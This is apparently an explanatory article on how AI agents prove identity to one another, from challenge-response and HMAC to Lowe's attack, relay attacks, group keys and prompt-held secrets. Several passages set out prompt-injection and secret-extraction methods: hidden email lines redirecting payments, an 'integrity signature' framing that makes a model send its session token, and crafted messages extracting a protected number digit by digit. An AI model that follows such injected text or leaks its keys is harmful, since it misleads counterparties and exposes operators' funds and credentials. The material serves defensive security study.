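# How AI agents prove their identity to one another: challenge-response, shared secrets, collusion and the single operator

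## What it means to identify an AI agent

An AI agent is a running AI system, today usually a large language model with software around it, that acts through tools and exchanges messages with other systems. Agent identity is the part of computer security concerned with how one agent can show another what it is and whom it acts for. Most of its methods come from cryptography and older work on logins and access rights. The need for them grew when agents of different companies began to deal with one another directly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a traveller's agent that arranges a trip with the agents of hotel and train companies. It lists agent spoofing, where one agent poses as another, among the risks of agent communication. Standards such as Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), introduced in April 2025, carry messages between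 agents like these.

A purchasing agent that buys packaging for a food company has agreed to pay a supplier 4,100 euros for 200 cartons. Before it pays, it receives a message saying that the supplier has changed banks and the money should go to a new account. The message ends with the words "supplier's agent", which anyone could have typed. The purchasing agent can pay, refuse or ask for proof, but to ask for proof it has to know what the sender should prove.

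### Five questions inside "who are you?"

The purchasing agent might check which key the sender holds. In cryptography, a secret key is a long number that lets its holder do something nobody else can, such as produce a tag that others can verify. If the sender shows that it holds the key used for last week's order confirmation, then both messages come from parties with access to that key, though the key alone doesn't reveal who those parties are.

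A separate question is which instance wrote the message. An instance is one run of a model with its own context, which is the text it has taken in so far. The supplier may have forty instances answering customers this morning, and only one of them negotiated the price of the cartons. The other thirty-nine have no record of the deal unless the supplier's software gives them one.

Identifying an agent can also mean identifying its program and model: the code, the model's trained weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the tools the agent can use. A buyer could reasonably accept new bank details from a program that copies account numbers from the supplier's ledger, but hesitate to accept them from one that generates them freely.

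The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its machine, prompt and keys. Agents have no legal personality, so if the 4,100 euros vanish, the food company needs an operator to pursue. The last element is intention, meaning what the sender is trying to bring about, which can be theft even when the message comes from the right company's machine.

Published schemes define an AI agent's identity differently. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a person or company has delegated to it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes four layers (a computational fingerprint, traces of behaviour, a key with its identifier, and delegated authority) and ties them to people's identifiers. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a useful identity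 record names the instance, its operator and the human or process that authorised it. The record also covers the agent's tools, the scope and duration of its permission, and the evidence someone would need to reconstruct its actions later. None of these schemes includes intent, and Otsuka and colleagues list checking it among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes.

### Why the answers come apart

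For a human seller, most questions of identity lead to one person. Whoever signed the order form also remembers the conversation and can be taken to court if the bank details turn out to be false. An agent has no body that ties its weights, prompt and credentials together. Somebody can copy or change any of these, and can change one without changing the others.

The plainest reason is that one configuration of an agent can run as thousands of instances at once, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, and nothing prevents an operator from giving them all the same key. Many operators do something close to this. The same report cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys (password-like strings that software presents to an online service), and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards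 and Technology (NIST), explains that an API key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. An operator can also restart or duplicate an instance, and cryptography alone cannot distinguish two copies of a key.

Even the number of agents is open to dispute. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, asks whether seventeen instances of Claude, Anthropic's language model, are one agent or seventeen. Counting by model gives one and counting by run gives seventeen. The paper's own principle is to count coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which could presumably give either answer, depending on whether the seventeen pursue a common plan. The paper also imagines an agent whose weights, prompt and context are replaced until nothing of the original is left. Counting by goals may well suit a court that has months to examine the evidence, but it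 is of little use to a purchasing agent that has a payment pending and can see only the other party's messages. The paper acknowledges that outsiders have to infer an agent's psychology from what it does.

The literature disagrees on whether behaviour can identify an agent. Otsuka and colleagues rule it out as an identity signal because the same prompt can lead the same model to different actions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* nevertheless makes behavioural traces one of its four layers. Both positions can be partly right, because a long record may distinguish two agents when a single reply, which is all the purchasing agent has, does not.

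Intention is the hardest question to separate from the others. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so text from an outsider can redirect it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose the real supplier's agent reads a customer's email with a hidden line telling it to send every buyer a new account number. An hour later, it sends the food company that number, which belongs to a thief's account. The key is still the supplier's, the instance is the one that negotiated, the program has not changed, and the operator is an honest carton maker. Otsuka and colleagues describe the general problem as authenticating the "container" of identity without its content, since an agent can pass a check and leave its mandate a moment later.

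Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that coordination between them can look like harmless exchange even to an observer who sees every message. If they are right, even a complete log of the negotiation would not show what the two sides intended.

### From a name to a decision

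Four steps lead from a claimed name to a payment, and everyday speech confuses the words for them. The first is identification, in which an agent claims a name. NIST's *Glossary*, part of its guidelines on digital identity, defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to only one entity within a given context. "Supplier's agent" doesn't meet that definition when the supplier is running forty instances, because the name could refer to any of them.

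Authentication means proving the claim. In NIST's definition, a claimant proves that it possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a key, that someone has already bound to an account. The guidelines assume that the subject behind the account is a natural person, which is one reason the definition is awkward to apply to software. The party that makes the claim is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier, which here is the purchasing agent.

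Authorisation is the decision whether a party may do a particular thing. The supplier may well let its sales agent quote prices but allow only its finance director to change bank details. It should then refuse the sales agent's request to change those details, even if the agent has perfectly proved its identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats authorisation as the central question for any service and authentication as the means of supplying the verifiable "who". The paper adds that when an agent acts for a user, both the agent software and the user must be authenticated, and the service must also capture what the user meant to delegate.

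Accountability means being able to show, after an act, who did it and who must answer for it. South warns that agents' actions often can't be told apart from their users', so a log records the user's name for something the user never saw. If the food company's purchasing manager had given the agent her password, the payment would appear in the books as hers.

NIST is working on guidance for these steps. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public separate questions about identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing. The authorisation questions include how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The project would initially cover agents inside enterprises and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, such as a stranger's sales agent approaching a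 buyer. The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still solicits comments through the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence).

### The tools

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. It is practically impossible to find a text that gives a chosen string, or two texts that give the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. If the purchasing agent stores the hash of the agreed contract, it can later detect a change of even one comma. The hash doesn't protect against a forger who can replace both the contract and the stored hash, because anyone can compute the hash of an altered contract.

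A message authentication code (MAC) solves that problem with a shared secret, a value that only the two parties are meant to know. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the secret, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. HMAC, the usual construction, runs the secret and the message through a hash function twice. Suppose the supplier sends "pay account 1111" with its tag. A thief who changes the number to 1112 cannot compute the new tag, so the comparison fails. But the food company holds the same secret and could have made the tag itself, so the tag would not convince a judge that the supplier wrote the message. NIST states that a MAC protects authenticity and integrity but does not provide non-repudiation, which is protection against a false denial.

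A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The owner makes a digital signature with the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. Here is a toy version of RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s. Suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message is the number 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The verifier computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the message. Anyone could work out this private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the signer signs a hash of the message. Only the private key can make the signature, so the signature supports non-repudiation as long as the owner has let nobody else use the key. Key pairs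 also work for encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the private key can decrypt it.

A signature has no date in it, so if the supplier signed "please pay 4,100 euros" in March, a thief can resend the message in October and the signature will still verify. This is called a replay. A nonce, a value that nobody uses twice with the same key, prevents it. The purchasing agent sends the number 58,213 and asks the supplier to sign its request together with that number, which the March message does not contain. According to NIST, a nonce need not be unpredictable. A simple counter qualifies, although some protocols also need a value that an attacker cannot guess in advance.

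### The attacker

Whether a proof of identity is reliable depends on what the attacker can do. The standard assumption goes back to *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983). The attacker can obtain every message on the network and alter it, replay it or send it under another name. He is also a legitimate user with his own keys, and can start a conversation with anyone. He cannot break the cryptography, tamper with the public directory of keys or learn another user's private key.

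A saboteur who can intercept and alter messages can learn a secret without breaking the cipher. In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, applied here to the carton trade, the buyer encrypts a confidential price limit with the supplier's public key and sends it with the buyer's name unencrypted. The supplier's program confirms receipt by encrypting the same figure with the public key of whoever is named as the sender. The saboteur intercepts the message, replaces the buyer's name with his own and forwards it. The program follows its rules and returns the price limit encrypted with the saboteur's public key, so he can read it. Dolev and Yao fix the exchange by moving the sender's name inside the encrypted part, and prove the fixed version secure. They then show that adding another layer of encryption, which looks like an improvement, makes it breakable again.

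Two of the model's assumptions fit AI agents poorly. It assumes that only the owner knows a private key, but an operator can give one key to a thousand instances. It also assumes that honest parties follow the protocol whatever a message contains, but prompt injection works by changing what an honest party does. The model still fits the exchange of keys and tags, and against such an attacker each of the five questions needs a different kind of proof.

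| Question | What the purchasing agent would learn | Proof it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Which key? | The sender has access to the key behind last week's confirmation | A fresh answer that only a holder of the key can compute |
| Which instance? | The sender is the run that negotiated the order | A key that exists only inside that run, and a trusted service's statement that ties the key to the run |
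| Which program and model? | The message comes from known code, weights and prompt | Attestation: signed evidence, from hardware or a trusted service, of what software is running |
| Which operator? | A named company answers for the message | A credential: a signed statement, from an issuer the buyer trusts, that ties the key to the company |
| What does it intend? | The request serves the supplier and not a thief | No cryptographic proof; only indirect evidence, such as past conduct or a call to the supplier's known number |

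## Challenge-response: proving possession of a key

Challenge-response is the usual way for one computer to show another that it holds a key without revealing the key. The verifier sends a fresh value, the challenge, and the prover returns an answer that nobody can compute without the key. A password gives weaker protection because whoever receives it can use it later. In Packt's textbook section *5.5 Challenge-response protocols*, the verifier picks the challenge at random at the start of each run.

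The purchasing agent can use this method to check whether the message about the new bank account comes from a party with access to the supplier's key. The exchange takes two or three short messages, but a design that omits one field can let a thief pass the check.

### A protocol with a shared secret

Suppose the food company and the supplier agreed on a secret K when they signed their contract. The check then takes two messages:

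1. The purchasing agent sends a nonce N.
2. The supplier's agent returns HMAC(K, N, "supplier", "buyer"), which is a tag over the nonce, the prover's name and the verifier's name, in that order.

The purchasing agent computes the tag itself and compares the result with the tag it received. Each agent's language model calls a small program that holds K and computes the tag, rather than doing the arithmetic itself.

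Without N, the tag would be the same string every time, and a thief who recorded it on Monday could replay it on Tuesday.

Including the names in the tag prevents a reflection attack, in which the thief gets the verifier to answer its own challenge. Suppose the tag were only HMAC(K, N). The thief connects to the purchasing agent, claims to be the supplier and receives the challenge 58,213, which he cannot answer. He then opens a second connection, again as the supplier, and asks the purchasing agent to prove its identity by answering 58,213. The purchasing agent also holds K, so it returns HMAC(K, 58,213). The thief sends that tag back over the first connection, and the purchasing agent accepts it. With the names included, the attack fails because the tag from the second connection covers "buyer", "supplier", while the first connection requires "supplier", "buyer".

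This defence depends on the two parties having different names, so the supplier's forty instances each need their own name to check one another. If two instances both go by "supplier", the order of the names no longer distinguishes them, and one could receive its own answer back and mistake it for the other's.

### A protocol with signatures

Shared secrets become awkward as the number of partners grows. If each pair among 100 agents needs its own secret, somebody has to distribute 4,950 of them. With signatures, 100 key pairs are enough, and the public halves can be published. The protocol again takes two messages:

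1. The purchasing agent sends a nonce N.
2. The supplier's agent returns a nonce of its own, M, and a signature over N, M, "supplier" and "buyer".

The toy RSA key from the previous section (public numbers 33 and 3, private number 7) shows why an old answer fails. Yesterday's challenge was 4, and the signature was 16. Today's challenge is 5. The supplier computes 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33, and the purchasing agent confirms that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. A thief who sends yesterday's 16 fails, because 16³ leaves a remainder of 4, not 5.

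M prevents the verifier from choosing all of the text that the supplier signs. If the supplier's agent signed whatever arrived as N, a dishonest buyer could send a sentence offering 200 cartons for one euro and get it back with a valid signature. Using the key only for identity checks is a further safeguard.

Including the verifier's name in the signed message prevents one form of relay. For example, a thief might run an online packaging marketplace that the supplier's agent logs in to with its usual key. During the login, the thief tells the purchasing agent that he is the supplier, receives N, and passes it on as the marketplace's own challenge. The supplier's agent signs it, and the thief hands the signature to the purchasing agent. If the signature covers only N and M, the purchasing agent accepts it. If it also covers the verifier's name, the purchasing agent rejects it, because the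 signed name is "marketplace" instead of "buyer". Including the prover's name matters when one key serves several names, such as when the supplier trades under two brands and only one has a contract with the food company.

### The mutual version

The supplier may also want to know that it is dealing with the real food company before it discusses bank accounts. Three messages are enough for both checks:

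1. The purchasing agent sends a nonce N1.
2. The supplier's agent returns a nonce N2 and HMAC(K, "message 2", N1, N2, "supplier", "buyer").
3. The purchasing agent returns HMAC(K, "message 3", N1, N2, "buyer", "supplier").

The second message proves to the purchasing agent that a holder of K has answered N1, and the third proves the same to the supplier's agent about N2. Each tag covers both nonces, so a thief can't combine messages from different sessions.

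Leaving out the seemingly redundant labels "message 2" and "message 3" caused problems in a widely used standard, ISO/IEC 9798. Other standards, including guidelines for European banks, require this family of identity-check protocols. In *Provably Repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 Standard for Entity Authentication*, Basin, Cremers and Meier (2012) ran an automatic search for attacks on 17 of the protocols. Most achieved a weak form of authentication, but the search found attacks on five protocols and two variants, even though the standard had already been revised several times.

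One of the five saves a message by using timestamps or counters instead of nonces. Each side sends a number, some optional text and a tag over the number, the receiver's name and the text. Because the opening message and the reply have the same format, an attacker can intercept the supplier's reply and deliver it to the purchasing agent as the opening of a new conversation. The tag is valid, so the purchasing agent wrongly concludes that the supplier has contacted it. If the text was "200 cartons", meant to confirm an existing order, the purchasing agent could read it as a new offer. When both parties have the same name, the attacker can also return an opening message to its sender as the reply.

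Basin and colleagues propose that every tag, signature or encrypted part should identify the protocol, its position in that protocol, and all the parties and their roles, unless there is a strong reason to hide the parties and roles. The team proved the repaired protocols secure against a Dolev-Yao attacker, even when many of the protocols run side by side with the same keys. Their tool generated the proofs in under 20 seconds on a laptop, and a second program checked them in under three hours. The working group behind the standard agreed to adopt the fixes. ISO/IEC's *IT Security techniques* (2019), the current edition of the standard's part on signatures, specifies ten protocols, and ISO has since confirmed that edition.

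### The Needham-Schroeder protocol and Lowe's attack

The best-known example of a faulty protocol built on sound cryptography comes from Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*. They assumed an intruder who controls the network, much like Dolev and Yao's. Their public-key protocol has seven messages, but four of them only fetch public keys from a server. The other three make up the identity check. If the purchasing agent wants to talk to the food company's bank, they run as follows:

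1. The purchasing agent picks a nonce, Na, and sends it with its own name, encrypted with the bank's public key.
2. The bank picks a nonce, Nb, and returns Na and Nb, encrypted with the purchasing agent's public key.
3. The purchasing agent returns Nb, encrypted with the bank's public key.

The argument for the protocol seems convincing. Only the bank can decrypt the first message, so whoever returns Na must be the bank. Only the purchasing agent can decrypt the second, so whoever returns Nb must be the purchasing agent, and it must want to talk to the bank.

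Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that the last step is wrong. His attacker is an ordinary network user with his own key pair, and the attack begins when an honest party contacts him. In this example, he is a dishonest carton dealer, and the purchasing agent wants a quote from him.

| Step | From and to | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchasing agent to dealer | Na and the purchasing agent's name, encrypted for the dealer |
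| 2 | Dealer, posing as the purchasing agent, to bank | Na and the purchasing agent's name, encrypted for the bank |
| 3 | Bank to purchasing agent, but the dealer intercepts it | Na and Nb, encrypted for the purchasing agent |
| 4 | Dealer to purchasing agent | The message from step 3, unchanged |
| 5 | Purchasing agent to dealer | Nb, encrypted for the dealer |
| 6 | Dealer, posing as the purchasing agent, to bank | Nb, encrypted for the bank |

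The dealer can't read the message he intercepts in step 3, but it has exactly the form of the reply the purchasing agent expects from him, with the agent's own nonce Na and a new one, Nb. So the purchasing agent decrypts it and sends him Nb. The dealer has used the purchasing agent as what cryptographers call an oracle, a party that performs an operation with its secret key for someone who lacks the key. The bank now believes it has a session with the purchasing agent.

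The dealer knows both nonces, so he can also impersonate the victim in later messages if the two parties use the nonces to prove who is writing. Others had suggested this use because only the two parties were supposed to know the nonces. Lowe points out that the dealer could send the bank an order, with both nonces attached, to transfer £1,000 from the victim's account to his own.

In Lowe's repair, the bank adds its own name to the second message, next to the nonces. When the dealer forwards that message, the purchasing agent finds the bank's name where it expects the dealer's, and stops. Needham and Schroeder had seen the same danger in the shared-secret protocol in their paper. There, the key server's reply has to name the intended partner, because an intruder could otherwise substitute himself, as they explain. They did not apply this rule to the second message of the public-key handshake.

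The mistake went unnoticed for 17 years, and an incorrect proof of the protocol appeared in the meantime. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe described the honest parties and the most capable intruder he could define as small formal programs, then used the tool FDR to search for sequences of events that violated the protocol's guarantees. FDR confirmed that the party that starts a session can be sure the other has taken part, but it found the attack when checking the opposite direction. It found no attack on the repaired version with one honest party on each side and a single session each. A search of that size could miss an attack that needs many sessions, so Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply one on the small system. For agents that hold thousands of conversations at once, the proof is more useful than the search.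 According to Basin and colleagues, a later login mechanism, published as RFC 3163, is presented as following the ISO standard but is open to an attack similar to Lowe's.

The 1978 protocol for shared secrets has a different weakness, which is that a thief can reuse an old session key. A server gives the first party a new session key, together with a packet that contains the same key, encrypted for the second party. The first party forwards the packet. The second party then sends a nonce encrypted with the session key and expects the nonce minus one in return. Suppose a thief has recorded an old packet and learned the session key inside it. He can resend the packet and answer the fresh nonce correctly because he has the key. His answer shows that the reply is new, but not that the key is new or still secret. *Authentication Revisited* acknowledges this criticism, which came from Denning and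 Sacco, and discusses a solution.

### How long a nonce has to be

If the purchasing agent sends the same nonce in two sessions, a thief who recorded the first answer can use it in the second.

If the agent draws its nonces at random from M possible values, n sessions give n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nonces, and each pair matches with a chance of 1/M. The chance of at least one repeat is therefore about 1 − e^(−n²/2M), which reaches one half when n is about 1.18 × √M. A 32-bit nonce has 2³² possible values, roughly 4.3 billion, so a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 sessions. With 128-bit nonces, the chance of any repeat after 2³² sessions is about (2³²)² / (2 × 2¹²⁸) = 2⁻⁶⁵, or 1 in 37 billion billion.

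A single purchasing agent may never hold 77,000 sessions. But if the food company runs a thousand instances under one name and key, an answer recorded from any instance is valid for all, and together they reach that number after 77 sessions each.

A repeated nonce helps the thief only if it comes up in a session where he is posing as the supplier. With 77,000 recorded answers to 32-bit nonces, each attempt has about a 1 in 56,000 chance of success. He can improve these odds without waiting for real sessions, because the supplier's agent doesn't check who is asking in the two-message protocol. He can pose as the food company, send a million different values and store the tags, which raises his chance to about 1 in 4,300 per attempt. Against 128-bit nonces, a million stored tags are practically useless.

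The same trick defeats a counter, even though a counter never repeats. If today's challenge was 58,213, the thief can ask the supplier's agent this evening for the answer to 58,214 and use it tomorrow. The challenge should therefore be unpredictable as well as new. The figures above also assume that every value is equally likely. An agent's software should take nonces from the operating system's random generator instead of using the language model to generate them, because models produce some numbers more often than others.

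### A challenge that the prover writes itself

Some designs for AI agents use the term challenge-response for a check in which the verifier sends no challenge. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents find tasks and build reputations through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Each agent generates a key pair and registers its public key. To authenticate, the agent writes its own challenge, such as "Authenticate me", signs it, and submits the challenge and signature to the contract. The contract works out from the signature which blockchain address made it, and accepts the agent if that address is registered and is also the one that called the contract.

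Nothing in the signed phrase, "Authenticate me", ties it to a particular time, and on a public blockchain anyone can copy it along with its signature. On its own, the phrase would therefore be open to a simple replay attack.

The comparison with the caller's address changes that judgement. If a thief submits the copied signature from his own account, the contract rejects him because his address doesn't match the supplier's address in the signature. To call from the supplier's address, he would have to sign a blockchain transaction with the supplier's private key. Ethereum, the blockchain that the design uses, also puts a counter in every transaction so that nobody can submit an old one again. Qi and colleagues don't mention this counter, but their scheme depends on it. The transaction proves that the key holder is acting now, and the signed phrase adds nothing to that proof. If a program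 outside the blockchain accepted the signed phrase as evidence of identity, a thief could replay a copy to impersonate the supplier.

For ordinary messages between agents, Qi and colleagues use timestamps. The sender signs the message together with the time, the contract checks that the timestamp is recent (they suggest within five minutes), and the receiver checks it again. This limits replay but doesn't rule it out. If a thief copies an order for 200 cartons and resends it within five minutes, the copy passes both checks and the order could be placed twice. The receiver could use each message's identifier to discard duplicates, but the paper describes no such check.

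Timestamps have the advantage of needing only one message, so they work when the receiver is offline. But they require all parties to have clocks that roughly agree, which Needham and Schroeder deliberately avoided. Having the contract issue a random challenge would require an extra transaction, and in Qi and colleagues' simulation a transaction took 2.18 seconds on average to confirm. That delay seems acceptable for registering an agent, though perhaps not for every message.

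The experiments don't show how secure the design is, because they included no impersonation or replay attempts. The simulation ran 20 agents for 50 rounds on a local test network and recorded measures such as task success, reputation and transaction costs. The paper's stated limitations include the assumption that agents cooperate.

### Relay through a correct protocol

Even a protocol with every field in place is vulnerable to one attack. Suppose a thief has given the purchasing agent a false network address for the supplier. He has one encrypted connection to the purchasing agent and another to the real supplier's agent, and he copies each message of the mutual protocol from one to the other. The nonces are fresh, the names are right and the tags are valid, because the two agents really are checking each other. When they have finished, the thief stops copying and, posing as the supplier,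 asks the purchasing agent to pay the 4,100 euros into a new account.

Lowe's repair doesn't help here. In his attack, the honest party meant to talk to the dealer, so it could detect the deception from the bank's name. Here, both parties name the partner they intend to reach. The purchasing agent's mistake is to treat everything that later arrives on the connection as the supplier's words because the initial check succeeded. Anyone can encrypt a message with the purchasing agent's public key and insert it into the conversation. Needham and Schroeder warned that later messages need their own protection.

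One remedy is to include the request in the check. If the supplier's tag covers N, the names and the new account number, the thief can forward the request but can't change the account number. Every later message that matters then needs a tag too, with a sequence number to fix its place in the conversation.

The other remedy, channel binding, ties the answer to the encrypted connection. The two ends of a connection secured with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, can each derive from their session keys a value unique to that connection. The prover includes this value in its tag, and the verifier compares it with the value at its own end. The thief in the middle has separate connections to the supplier and the purchasing agent, each with its own value. The supplier's tag covers the value of its connection, which doesn't match the one the purchasing agent expects, so the check fails.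 If the thief instead relays the encrypted data between the two agents, they share one connection and the values match, but he can only delay or block the data, not read or change it.

Channel binding is harder to use when the encrypted connection ends at a gateway, as it does in many companies. The gateway passes messages on to the agents behind it, and they don't know the connection's value unless the gateway supplies it. The program that holds the key must also take the value from its own connection, never from a message. If the language model can give that program any text to sign, a thief can use prompt injection to make the supplier's agent produce a tag for the thief's connection to the purchasing agent. Channel binding doesn't stop him then, because he is using the agent as an oracle, as Lowe's dealer did.

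### What a passed check establishes

Cremers, Mauw and de Vink (2006) note that there is no general consensus on what authentication should mean, and that the literature contains a hierarchy of properties from weak to strong. Aliveness, near the bottom, means roughly that the named partner has taken part in some exchange. Agreement is stronger and means that both sides end with the same values for the data they exchanged. The purchasing agent needs agreement on the account number, because aliveness would show only that the supplier's agent is running somewhere.

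If the purchasing agent uses the full protocol with channel binding, and the supplier's key program signs only for its own connection, a correct answer shows that someone able to use the supplier's key responded after the agent sent its nonce. It also shows that the answer was meant for the food company and for this connection. The answer could come milliseconds or hours after the nonce, so the purchasing agent should set a time limit.

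"Someone able to use the key" could be any of the forty instances if they share the key, an employee of the supplier with access to the server, or a thief who copied the key last month. The check also can't show what software computed the answer, which requires a different kind of challenge, about the agent's running state. A supplier's agent that sends out a thief's account number because of a prompt injection will still pass every time.

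## Shared secrets: proving membership of a group

If the supplier's forty instances all hold the secret K, any of them can answer the purchasing agent's challenge. That can be enough when an agent only needs to know that the other party belongs to the group, as when a warehouse agent releases cartons to any agent of its own company. The simplest proof of membership is a secret that every member holds and nobody else does, but language-model agents are bad at keeping secrets.

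### What a valid tag proves, and to whom

When only two parties share K, the receiver can tell who made a tag by elimination. Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer (2004) explain in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* that Bob knows he didn't send the message and that only he and Alice have the key, so Alice must have sent it. In a group of 1,200 holders, the receiver can rule out only itself, which leaves 1,199 candidates. Adding a name to the tagged text doesn't help, because instance 18 can compute HMAC(K, N, "instance 17", "buyer") as easily as instance 17 can.

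Even if only Alice and Bob hold the key, the tag on Alice's message wouldn't convince an outsider that she sent it, because Bob could have made the tag himself. This is a problem if they dispute an order, but Borisov and colleagues wanted this property, usually called deniability, for private conversation. In their chat protocol, Alice signs only the values from which she and Bob derive a shared secret, and she authenticates her messages with MACs. A group member that wants outsiders to be able to attribute its messages has to sign them, as some agents proposed to do with their posts on an improvised message board in 2026.

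### One group key, pairwise keys or key pairs

Suppose an operator runs 1,200 agents that must recognise one another. It can give all of them the same secret, give every two agents a secret of their own, or give each agent a public and private key.

| | One group key | Pairwise secrets | Key pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number needed | 1 secret | 719,400 secrets | 1,200 key pairs |
| Secrets each agent holds | 1 | 1,199 | 1 private key |
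| What a correct answer shows | Some holder of the group key answered | The named agent's secret was used, if the verifier didn't use it itself | Somebody used the named agent's private key |
| What a thief can do with one agent's secrets | Pose as any member to any other | Pose as that agent to everyone, and as anyone to that agent | Pose as that agent to everyone |
| How to remove an agent | Give the other 1,199 a new key | Delete one secret from each of the others | Tell the others to reject one public key |

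The middle figure is 1,200 × 1,199 / 2, because each agent needs a separate secret with each of the 1,199 others, and two agents share each secret. Adding one more agent would require 1,200 new secrets.

Each pair of agents can create a shared secret without anyone distributing it. Borisov and colleagues use the Diffie-Hellman method. In an example with small numbers, everyone knows 23 and 5. One agent privately picks 4 and publishes the remainder of 5⁴ divided by 23, which is 4. Another privately picks 3 and publishes the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. The first agent then computes 10⁴ and the second computes 4³. Both divide by 23 and get the remainder 18, which is their shared secret. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees both published values has no known practical way to find the secret. Each agent signs its published value so that the other knows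 whose it is.

A group key is much easier to set up, but it causes problems later. In *Secret Handshakes from Pairing-Based Key Agreements*, Balfanz, Durfee and colleagues (2003) point out that nobody can trace a leaked key to the member who leaked it, that the whole group must change keys whenever a member is removed, and that members can't use the key to distinguish roles such as sales agent and finance director.

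The risk of a leak also grows with the size of the group. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of leaking the key during its lifetime, and the leaks are independent. The chance that no agent leaks the key is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one does is about 70%. To keep the group's risk below 1%, the operator would have to reduce each agent's risk to about 1 in 120,000.

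Agents that run the same model with the same prompt probably don't leak independently, because a malicious web page that fools one will probably fool others. In the extreme case, either all 1,200 agents leak or none do, and the chance of any leak falls from 70% to 0.1%. This correlation makes a group key look better, because the first leak compromises it and further leaks do no more harm, but it makes key pairs look worse, because an operator who expected to replace one or two could lose all 1,200 at once.

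The 0.1% is only an illustration. For comparison, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through material the agents read. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover deliberate attacks across 41 scenarios, not key leakage, but an agent that reads strangers' messages all day may face many attempts.

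### Secrets in the prompt

If an operator puts K in an agent's prompt, K is in the same stream of text as the customers' emails, and everything the model writes can depend on K. Telling the model to keep the prompt confidential isn't much protection. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that over 80% of the applications it examined on commercial platforms leaked the content of their system prompts, and about half of the developers concerned had included instructions against this. Access secrets made up only 1.6% of the leaked information, but one of them was an API key for a map service, which the developer of a popular travel planner had written into the prompt.

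In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attacker can extract a secret that a model refuses to reveal. They built a personal assistant whose files included a random nine-digit number standing in for a US Social Security number. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed the number in 350 direct requests each. The team then used reinforcement learning to write a message that made the assistant encode the first digit as a number of exclamation marks, and sent a follow-up asking for the remaining digits in the same form. They recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude and 29 of 70 with Gemini.

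Short secrets can leak without any malicious message. The same team told eight models to protect a random number and then gave them harmless tasks, such as listing numbers of the same length. A small model trained on the answers recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of the four-digit secrets from Claude. Fairoze and colleagues propose that a model told to protect 47 avoids writing 47, which leaves a gap that an observer can detect. Stronger warnings can make this worse. When they replaced a terse instruction with a long confidentiality policy, the share of digits they recovered from Claude rose from 5%, no better than guessing, to 64%.

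This passive leakage is a danger to a PIN rather than a proper key. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more, and the best result at eight digits was 41% of the digits correct. A 128-bit key written as a decimal number has up to 39 digits. The exclamation-mark attack is more worrying for keys because the assistant itself copies out the secret, although the experiment didn't go beyond nine digits.

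The wording of an attack can matter more than its purpose. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested GPT-4o, by then an old model, by giving it a session token to protect and a web page to summarise. The model ignored ten kinds of openly worded instructions to send the token elsewhere. When the page described the token as an "integrity signature" that had to accompany the summary, the model sent it in all 20 trials. Other wordings of the same trick had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, and the ChatGPT product resisted in all 48 valid trials. An agent that routinely authenticates its messages could be especially easy to fool this way, since it expects to attach something called a signature. If it can see the key, it may attach the key instead of a tag.

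### Moving the key out of the agent's reach

The usual remedy is to replace each agent's own key program with a separate signing service that holds the key. The service checks which instance sent the request and returns only the tag. The language model never sees K, so no message can make it reveal K. The operator also has to protect only one copy of the key instead of 1,200.

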